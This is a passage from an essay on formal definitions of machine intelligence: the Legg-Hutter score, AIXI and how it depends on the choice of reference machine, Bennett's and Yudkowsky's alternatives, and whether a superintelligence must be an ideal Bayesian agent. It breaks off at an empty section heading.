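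They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, or *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The exact length depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*. Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment that has an elaborate structure but gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy, yet it gets a low weight because it is complex.

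Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power −K. This is also the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is the sum, over all environments μ, of weight times success:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V stands for the "ability to achieve goals", the sum covers the "wide range of environments", and the weights represent Occam's razor.

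Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and that a specialist and a generalist earn the following rewards:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | | **0.575** | **0.55** |

The specialist scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575 and the generalist 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. The specialist therefore counts as slightly more intelligent, although the generalist earns four times as much in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.47). This is an odd result for a definition that emphasises breadth, and one more environment could reverse it. If the specialist again earned 0.2 and the generalist 0.8 in a fourth environment of 4 bits, the generalist would lead by 0.6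 to 0.5875. The full score includes infinitely many environments, and in an ordinary programming language none of them has a 1-bit description, so no single environment has half the weight.

### How some agents compare

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter could still rank some simple agents without calculating it. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that has a tiny weight in the score. A simple learner that records which actions tend to earn reward after each observation, and usually repeats them, scores higher than both.

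This learner is still very limited. It fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A version with a longer memory succeeds there but fails on a playground slide, where climbing earns no immediate reward and sliding down afterwards earns far more than resting at the bottom. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb.

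Legg and Hutter argue that this order supports the definition because it matches intuition. The support is only modest, because almost any weights would produce the same order. Each improved learner can exploit every regularity that its predecessor could, and some others, so it nearly dominates its predecessor.

Human scores are harder to predict, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses, which is little help in an arbitrary computable environment. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and left the question to experiment. Anyone who was sure in 2007 that people were more intelligent than any existing algorithm could have treated a low human score as a reason to reject the definition.

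### AIXI

Hutter had described the agent with the highest score before the score was defined. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he observed a smooth series in nature from crystals through viruses, bacteria, plants and apes to humans, and he looked for an ordering that would include every possible system. If the ordering had a largest element, that would be the most intelligent system possible, and Hutter proposed a candidate that became known as AIXI.

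AIXI combines two older theories. According to decision theory, an agent that knows the relevant probabilities should choose the action with the highest expected reward. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how to make predictions without knowing the probabilities, by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. In theory, if a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make E mistakes, Solomonoff's method would make at most E plus a number that grows like the square root of E.

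AIXI works as follows:

1. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each a starting probability that halves with every bit of complexity.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predicted what happened gain probability, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
3. It considers every possible plan, including how it would respond to whatever it learned on the way, and calculates each plan's expected total reward across the remaining hypotheses.
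4. It takes the first action of the best plan and returns to step 2.

Suppose AIXI has ruled out every environment in the table except 2 and 3, and both predicted its observations equally well. Environment 2 has twice the weight of environment 3, so its probability is 2/3. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.6 in environment 2 and 0 in environment 3, so its expected reward is 0.4. Pressing the right button gives 0.3 in environment 2 and 0.9 in environment 3, so its expected reward is 0.5. AIXI presses the right button, although the left one is better in the more likely environment. AIXI also explores without a built-in drive for curiosity, because the plan with the highest expected reward sometimes involves trying something new.

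AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by construction. The score is the total reward an agent can expect if its environment is chosen at random with probabilities given by the weights, and AIXI maximises this quantity using the same weights. Other agents can beat it in particular environments. In the game with the twenty notes, AIXI would presumably get shot and the dim player might not. But any agent that beats AIXI in some environments must lose to it by at least as much in others, after weighting.

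Legg and Hutter openly say that they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's place at the top is therefore not evidence that the definition is right. Theorems about how well AIXI learns would be better evidence, and Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

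No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity K of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search through all strings until it found one with a complexity of more than a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Some uncomputable quantities can be approximated by a program whose guesses converge on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they are close enough. Hutter (2012) put AIXI in this class in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that by default it doesn't belong there. One problem is that when two actions are equally good, it may be impossible to establish that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within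 a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and with a suitable definition of future reward, a computer can approximate that agent in this way.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but its computing time doubles with each extra bit of length, so allowing programs of even 100 bits multiplies the time by about 10³⁰. A much cruder approximation is practical. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

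### From human level to AIXI

Researchers now also use the score to think about machines far beyond human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the end. It defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity.

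Genewein and colleagues set a very high standard for ASI. It would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom refused to count a company as a superintelligence, but they allow an ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

They don't think they need an exact boundary between AGI and ASI, because it is enough that the two are far apart on a continuum. They also write that their use of the Legg-Hutter score "is not literal". They define both AGI and ASI by comparison with people rather than by calculating a score, and take from the theory an idea of where progress leads. A specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the range of tasks widens, AIXI must eventually do better if both have the same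 training data.

Some readers may find "all computable tasks" too broad a range for measuring intelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the score could be restricted to tasks of "current and future human interest", though a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It would also make the scale depend on human interests, which an objective quantity shouldn't do. They also expect real systems to perform well above human level on some tasks and below it on others. If two such systems each did better on some tasks, both would still have definite scores, and the weights given to the tasks would determine which scored higher.

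### The case for objectivity

Legg and Hutter call their measure objective for several reasons. An agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents exist, as an IQ does, or on a judge's opinion, as the result of a Turing test does. The measure also doesn't favour human senses or culture, because it rests on computation, and every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. They add that an agent with a very high score would do well in most simple environments and many complex ones, so it would be a powerful and flexible machine. This is their most persuasive point, because it holds however intelligence is defined.

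Legg and Hutter use the example of randomness to argue that a definition of intelligence can be useful even if nobody can calculate the quantity it defines. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they instead defined randomness as passing some list of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the definition and improve the tests. This is a good argument, and it also counts against Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure.

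Another objection is that a gigantic table of stored answers could earn a high score without any thought. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a system performs, not how it works. But people who believe that intelligence is partly a matter of how a mind reaches its answers won't accept it, and the formula can't show that they are wrong.

The weights are more contentious. For every environment in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks at the next step. If both counted equally, an agent would gain nothing on average by noticing the pattern. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems, which some critics have used to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights and theirs are unequal. They are right, but this means that a learner is more intelligent than a random agent on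 their scale only because the weights favor simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Halving the weight with each bit is not entirely arbitrary, because the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each bit, and weights that fell much more slowly would add up to infinity. But the weights could fall faster, or depend on something besides length. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest also taking a program's running time into account, so that a short program that takes extremely long to finish no longer counts as simple. This would change the weights and could change how some agents rank.

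In their survey of definitions, Legg and Hutter admit that it is difficult to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one. Their claim to objectivity is therefore best read as applying to the score, not to the decision to call it intelligence. Once people adopt the formula and fix a reference machine, their opinions don't affect which of two agents scores higher.

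## Does the universal definition give one ranking of agents?

The universal definition gives a separate ranking for every reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula weights an environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the reference machine's programming language. Infinitely many languages can express every possible program, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

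### The same two agents in another language

In the earlier example with three environments, the specialist narrowly beat the generalist because environment 1, the specialist's best, had the largest weight. Suppose that another language reverses the lengths of the programs, so that environment 1 takes 3 bits and environment 3 takes only 1:

| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
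|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Old score** | | | **0.575** | **0.55** |
| **New score** | | | **0.275** | **0.6625** |

The generalist now scores more than twice as high as the specialist, although neither agent has changed and no program's length has changed by more than two bits.

Languages can differ far more than this. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that prints this record is almost certainly about a million bits long. But someone could define a new language in which the one-bit program "0" prints the record, while any program that begins with "1" runs as ordinary code from the second bit onwards. The new language can express everything the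 ordinary one can, with programs one bit longer. A computer fed random bits would print the record with probability about 2 to the power −1,000,000 in the ordinary language and at least 1/2 in the new one. The same trick works for environments, so anyone can define a language that gives half the total weight to an environment of their choice.

### Why prediction survives the change

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the length of the shortest program for a task can depend on the programming language. If an interpreter for language B is c bits long when written in language A, then any program in B also runs in A with the interpreter in front of it. The shortest program in A is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one in B, whatever the program does. The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. A difference of a few thousand bits is trivial when the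 shortest program is a billion bits long, so researchers often treat the choice of language as a detail.

For prediction, there is a good case that the choice of reference machine matters little. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that some program generates, its number of mistakes can't exceed a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to that complexity, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes, even if the sequence is infinite. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the argument to trained models that imitate the method. A bound on their average error keeps its form when the reference machine changes, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. With an interpreter of 100 bits, about as much as twelve letters of text, two machines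 could give the same hypothesis weights that differ by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

The Legg-Hutter score has no comparable protection. The theorem limits how much any weight can change, but a factor of four was enough to reverse the ranking in the table.

Mistakes in acting are also harder to correct than mistakes in predicting. A weather forecaster sees whether it rained regardless of the forecast, and so can correct bad starting assumptions over time. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought, and it can't undo an action that ends all future reward.

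### How to make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. The simplest of their proofs keeps AIXI as it is and changes the weights in the score:

1. Take AIXI with any reference machine, and call its first action *a*.
2. Define an environment that gives a reward of 0 for ever if the agent's first action is *a*, and the full reward of 1 for ever if it is anything else. This environment is computable even though AIXI isn't, because its program only has to contain the single action *a*.
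3. Give this environment 0.999 of the total weight, and divide the other 0.001 among all computable environments in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.
4. AIXI earns nothing in the heavily weighted environment and at most 1 in the others, so it scores at most 0.001. Any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

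An agent that tossed a coin to choose between two first actions would score about 0.5. A version of AIXI designed for the new weights would avoid the fatal action and score at least 0.999. But it would be a different agent, and another change of weights could make it fail in the same way.

Leike and Hutter also keep the score the same and change AIXI's own starting probabilities. They construct what they call a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy, such as "do nothing". For "do nothing", this prior assigns nearly all the probability to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent does anything else. It assigns the rest to the ordinary mixture.

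Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the dogmatic environment, and doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. While the agent does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds. Any other action earns 0 with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. AIXI therefore does nothing, and continues to do nothing unless the expected reward of that choice falls to about 0.01. It never learns that other actions wouldn't be punished, because it would have to try one to find out.

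A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI worse than chance. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prescribed policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy, even though random guessing would get half of them right. If AIXI maximized only its next reward, it would predict well, because the threat of later punishment wouldn't affect its choices.

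### What remains of the ranking

On an ordinary machine, a dogmatic AIXI scores almost the same as the policy its prior prescribes. If that policy is bad enough, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, which is the score of an agent that tries to minimise its reward. But on the machine with the dogmatic prior for "do nothing", the AIXI that uses this prior has the highest score by construction, and an agent that does nothing scores almost the same. Any computable policy can get arbitrarily close to the highest score if the machine is chosen this way.

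For agents with a limited lifetime, one machine even gives them all the same score. Suppose there are two possible actions. Every program on this machine begins with a key that has one bit for each step of the agent's life. Wherever the key has a 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose. All keys are equally likely, so the environment in effect receives random actions, whatever the agent does.

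A table of stored answers, as in the earlier objection to the score, can do well on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so an agent can come close to AIXI's score by copying AIXI's actions for long enough, whatever it does afterwards. With a discount of 5 per cent per step, everything after the first 135 steps is worth less than a thousandth of the total. A table of AIXI's responses over those steps would be finite, though with only two possible inputs per step it would have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ entries, and no general method exists for filling them in. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would score within a thousandth of the maximum.

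Dominance needs no weights, but over all computable environments it doesn't rank any agent above another. Suppose that two agents act alike up to some point, and then one goes left and the other goes right. Some environment leads them both to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever to the agent that goes left and 0 to the other. Another environment reverses these rewards, so neither agent dominates the other. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. This includes AIXI, which Hutter had shown to be Pareto optimal in 2002, and an agent that always presses the same button.

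No ranking therefore holds on every machine. Either of those two environments can have nearly all the weight, so if two agents ever act differently while reward is still at stake, one machine ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher. For theories that depend on a reference machine, *Realism about the external world* (2026) sensibly counts only the predictions that hold for every choice of machine. This rule excludes every ranking of intelligence, but it keeps many predictions because the probabilities from any two machines stay within fixed multiples of each other.

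Hutter helped write both the definition and the strongest case against its objectivity. He and Leike call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" and AIXI "a relative theory". "Relative" seems the better word, because once a reference machine is chosen, the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### The search for a natural machine

There is no accepted criterion for what makes a machine natural, which weakens the objection that nobody would use such contrived ones. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, and hope that their results will guide the search for better ones.

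One proposal is to count a machine as natural only if it and some standard machine can each run the other with a short interpreter. This excludes the coin-toss language, whose interpreter would have to contain a million random bits. It is less effective at excluding dogmatic priors. With odds of 100 to 1, the dogmatic machine needs fewer than ten extra bits to run the ordinary one. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the odds, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. The test also requires a standard machine, and Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice from the natural machine to the standard one.

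Müller tried to avoid relying on a standard by imagining a random walk among machines, in which random input bits determine which machine the current one emulates next. Such a walk should seldom arrive at an unnatural machine, because the ordinary language needs a million bits to emulate the coin-toss language, while the coin-toss language needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled into fixed proportions, these would be natural weights for averaging over all machines.

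The proportions never settle. Müller constructed an endless series of machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue along the series forever and never return. He also found a more general obstacle, which comes from renaming a machine's outputs, for example by swapping every 0 with a 1. The renamed machines emulate one another as easily as the originals do, so a machine and its renamed version must have equal weights. But there are infinitely many ways to rename outputs, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but renaming turns each of these into another set that works just as well.

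Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail. That may be too strong, since a criterion for choosing one could use something other than how easily machines emulate one another. Physics might supply such a criterion, but he points out that the same problem arises there. For example, a description of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and neither order is the right one.

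Averaging over machines still has not solved the problem. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies predictors that start with a weight for every universal machine and combine the machines' predictions. These form exactly the same class as predictors that start with a single machine, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights over machines. Young's predictors can revise these weights as they see more data, and their average excess error shrinks towards zero. This is useful for prediction, but it doesn't determine how to weight environments when comparing two agents.

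The problem may be small in practice for very unequal agents. The proofs give nearly all the weight to one peculiar environment. Under most languages that programmers use, a capable learner would probably rank above an agent that acts at random. Nobody has proved this, though, and real interpreters are so long that the invariance theorem permits enormous changes in the weights. There is little reason to expect the rankings to agree on closer comparisons, such as the one between the specialist and the generalist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. AIXI does have few parameters, but one of them is the reference machine, and changing it can reverse any ranking.

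### More exploration, or fewer tasks

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent, BayesExp, explores more. In every computable environment, its average performance approaches the best still possible, whatever the reference machine. A dogmatic prior wouldn't hold BayesExp back forever, because the agent would eventually try something else.

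The extra exploration leads BayesExp to take actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weak. In the environment with the fatal first action, an agent that takes that action counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more. Exploration also improves the agents without changing how they are scored, so the ranking of any two agents still depends on the machine.

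Legg and Hutter cited a theorem that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent can. The theorem doesn't help here, because no agent can do this across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter mention that Bayesian agents do succeed in a narrower class of environments, where the agent sees the full state and can always recover from its mistakes, provided it also plans ever further ahead. In real environments, some mistakes are irreversible.

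Another reply is to leave out environments that nobody cares about, such as one that only tests whether the agent pressed the left button first. Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of how useful an AI system is in ours, but they think excluding some worlds would require strong extra assumptions. A milder option is to choose a reference machine on which the relevant environments have short programs. They grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training an approximately universal agent on it.

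This is sensible and would probably get rid of the absurd rankings. But it replaces the choice of machine with a choice of data, because someone has to decide which sources are interesting. A collection full of mathematics and a collection full of conversation would make different environments count as simple, so the same two agents could rank differently under each.

### A dilemma for prediction

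Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that prediction is robust to the choice of machine only for predictors that nobody can build. That would weaken the hope of finding an objective standard for prediction after giving up on one for ranking agents.

Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so Solomonoff's method predicts another zero. In what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter, so the method predicts a one. (The word alludes to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Things already observed are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue.) Defenders of the method reply that predictions based on different languages almost always converge as data accumulate. They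 also respond to the separate complaint that no computer can run the method by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't give both replies.

The reason comes from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which the next bit is never the one the predictor rates as more likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. For a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, such a sequence can be as simple as all zeros. Different predictors can give zero probability to different sequences, but the proof of convergence requires them to give zero probability to the same events. Two approximations that don't may disagree forever, and the same evidence may even increase their disagreement.

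One answer is that the approximations are only tools for reporting an agent's real probabilities, which are uncomputable and do converge. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have uncomputable probabilities. Another answer is to accept only approximations that share their blind spots, but that would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which a universal method was supposed to avoid. Neth's argument shows only that sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to converge, not that they will diverge. But that guarantee was the main reason to think the choice of machine is harmless.

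### Bennett's alternative

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) traces the failure of AIXI to a larger mistake he calls *computational dualism*, in which AI researchers treat intelligence as a property of software. He compares this to Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. A program f₁ does nothing until an interpreter f₂ turns it into behaviour, and the environment f₃ determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Performance is therefore f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about f₁ alone means little because a different interpreter could change the outcome.

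This is right about programs, but it doesn't quite fit the problem with the score. In the proof with the fatal first action, AIXI's behaviour stays the same and only the weights of the environments change. A robot with a fixed body and hardware would have the same difficulty.

Bennett instead describes mind, body and environment as a single system, and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. He replaces simplicity with *weakness*. The weakest policy rules out the least while still fitting the examples. If the examples are 2, 4 and 8, the rules "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, the first rule allows five and the second four, so "even numbers" is weaker. Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise, and he derives an upper limit on intelligence from this.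 In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies instead of simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that simplicity depends entirely on vocabulary. In a vocabulary with a word for everything, every behaviour has a one-word description, so none is simpler than another. He suggests that simple rules tend to generalise well in practice because engineers and natural selection give short forms to versatile rules. This plausibly explains why Occam's razor works as well as it does.

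Weakness is less clearly objective. Assuming that all tasks are equally likely is also a choice of weights. Bennett defends it as impartial, arguing that the world determines what exists but not which goals are preferable. But both weakness and what counts as a single task depend on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has words only for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, "even numbers" allows five of them and "powers of two" allows all six, which reverses the order of the two rules. Bennett's upper limit avoids this by including every possible word, but he accepts that no finite system can reach it.

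In a later survey, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) ranks systems by a form of dominance, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others too. This requires no weights, but it leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

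## Is a superintelligence an ideal Bayesian agent by definition or by discovery?

Many people who never use the Legg-Hutter score picture a superintelligence as something like AIXI. It would assign a probability to every possibility, revise these probabilities correctly as evidence came in, and always choose the action with the highest expected utility. This picture could be a discovery about very capable minds, or it could follow from how some writers define "intelligence".

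The difference matters because people base predictions on the idea that a superintelligence is an ideal Bayesian agent. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself, and therefore rejected the scenario in which a machine makes itself superintelligent and destroys humanity. If a superintelligence need not resemble the model, such arguments are weaker, whichever side they support.

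### Bostrom's optimal agent

In a box in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an "optimal Bayesian agent" that closely resembles AIXI but differs in two ways. Its hypotheses describe the entire world in full detail, while AIXI's describe the environment it interacts with. It also has a utility function, whereas AIXI receives rewards from outside. This function gives each possible world a number for how desirable it is by the agent's own basic preferences.

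Bostrom compares probability to sand on a large sheet of paper. Each possible world has an area of the paper, simpler worlds have larger areas, and the sand starts as an even layer. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent removes the sand from their areas and spreads it evenly over the remaining areas. Suppose four worlds hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the sand, and an observation rules out the first. The other three then hold 50, 33 and 17 per cent.

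No physical computer could do this for all possible worlds. Bostrom considers only worlds made up of a single computer monitor in empty space, with a million pixels that are each permanently on or off. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 such worlds, a number with 301,030 digits. This is more than the number of computations anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe.

Bostrom calls this agent an ideal and doesn't claim that a superintelligence would be one. He describes AI research as a search for shortcuts that approximate the ideal while giving up some optimality or generality. He also mentions other notions of optimality. His reasons for using this one are largely practical. Many learning algorithms that look different turn out to be special cases of the same mathematics, so researchers can compare them. A faster method of Bayesian inference can also improve computer vision,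 robotics and genetics all at once.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and says that this is "for our purposes". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could plan brilliantly around his odd preference, so he could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom uses the word this way because he considers planning skill the most relevant thing to know about a system for predicting what it would do.

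Bostrom, the writer most associated with the picture of a superintelligence as an ideal Bayesian agent, adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in this sense in every domain. He also considers very intelligent systems so alien that they have nothing like beliefs or desires. Such systems would not be ideal Bayesian agents, which by definition have both, in the form of probabilities and utilities.

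### Optimisation power and efficiency

Yudkowsky's approach measures what an agent achieves and ignores how it reasons. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggests ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counting those at least as good as the one it brought about. The smaller their share of the total, the greater the agent's *optimisation power*, which he measures in bits:

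optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. An outcome in the best millionth would take about 20 bits.

The result depends on whose preferences go into the formula. For an agent with the opposite preferences, the same outcome is the seventh best of eight and scores only 0.19 bits. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we group the six worst as "failure", there are three outcomes, and the second best scores 0.58 bits. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, we can't count them and have to choose a measure instead, such as the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing.

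Yudkowsky didn't equate these bits with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He explained efficiency as optimisation power relative to the resources used. This answers the economist Robin Hanson's objection that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals, and "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But the definition also requires someone to decide how many seconds of computing are equivalent to a joule of energy, and which domains count.

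Another reader pointed out that climbing a single hill can score as many bits as the harder task of finding the highest of many peaks. Yudkowsky answered that a problem can be hard for one mind and routine for another. That seems right, but then the number of bits doesn't measure how clever an agent had to be.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, instead defines a superintelligence by comparison with people. Its entry *Superintelligent* requires a machine to be far better than every human in every cognitive domain, except where nobody could do better, as in noughts and crosses. A superintelligence can make mistakes, but humans shouldn't be able to predict their direction. It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but if a human can see a reason why its estimate would be 10 per cent too low, it has already allowed for that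 reason. Humans also shouldn't be able to think of a plan that would achieve its goals better than its own plan would.

This standard, which Arbital calls *efficiency* relative to humans, is much easier to meet than the Bayesian ideal. A chess engine can meet it with imperfect moves, as long as no human could improve on them. But the standard is also strict, because a single blunder that a human can spot counts against a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, holding that such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

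### The argument that it is a choice

Someone who thinks the Bayesian picture is a matter of definition could argue as follows:

1. Behaviour is optimal only relative to a prior (the agent's starting probabilities) and a utility function.
2. The theory of ideal Bayesian agents doesn't determine which prior or which utility function to use.
3. To call an agent intelligent because it comes close to such an optimum is to pick one strand of the everyday concept, effectiveness in pursuing given goals.
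4. People could reasonably pick other strands, and these would rank some minds differently.
5. So the claim that a superintelligence must behave like an ideal Bayesian agent follows partly from a choice of definition.

A small invented case illustrates premise 1. A mining robot can drill in the east, which yields 10 tonnes of copper if the ore runs that way and nothing otherwise, or in the west, which yields 4 tonnes for certain. Three robots differ only in their starting points:

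| Robot | Probability that the ore runs east | Value of copper | Expected utility, east | Expected utility, west | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Tonnes | 5 | 4 | East |
| 2 | 0.3 | Tonnes | 3 | 4 | West |
| 3 | 0.5 | Square root of tonnes | 1.58 | 2 | West |

All three robots choose optimally, given their priors and utility functions. If the ore runs east, robot 1 gets two and a half times as much copper as the others, but nothing in the theory makes it a better reasoner.

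Premise 2 is also hard to deny. The rules of probability exclude inconsistent priors and little else. Yudkowsky writes in *Standard agent properties* that without something like Occam's razor, Bayesian inference "does not much constrain" an agent's conclusions. Bostrom adds a preference for simple worlds as an assumption, along with any background knowledge the programmers want to include. Measuring simplicity requires a language, and Leike and Hutter proved that the wrong language can cripple AIXI.

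The choice of utility function is also open, including whose wishes it represents. Bostrom uses it to represent what the agent wants, while *Optimal agents* (Hay, 2005) uses it to represent what we want, so an optimal agent is one that serves us best. A machine could therefore be optimal in Bostrom's sense but serve us terribly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* introduces AIXI as a strategy for avoiding these choices by requiring optimal behaviour for every environment and every utility function at once. But no agent can do best in every environment, so somebody still has to decide how much each one counts.

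Premise 3 also has good support, since even Bostrom's agent combines two strands of the concept of intelligence, believing what its evidence supports and being good at getting what it wants. *Superintelligence 9*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that an agent might get what it wants without having true beliefs, and compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours survival and not truth. A deer that takes every rustle for a wolf is nearly always wrong, but it may outlive a deer with more accurate beliefs. The everyday meaning of "intelligent" doesn't determine which deer is more intelligent.

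Premise 4 needs actual rivals to the Bayesian ideal, and there are at least three.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

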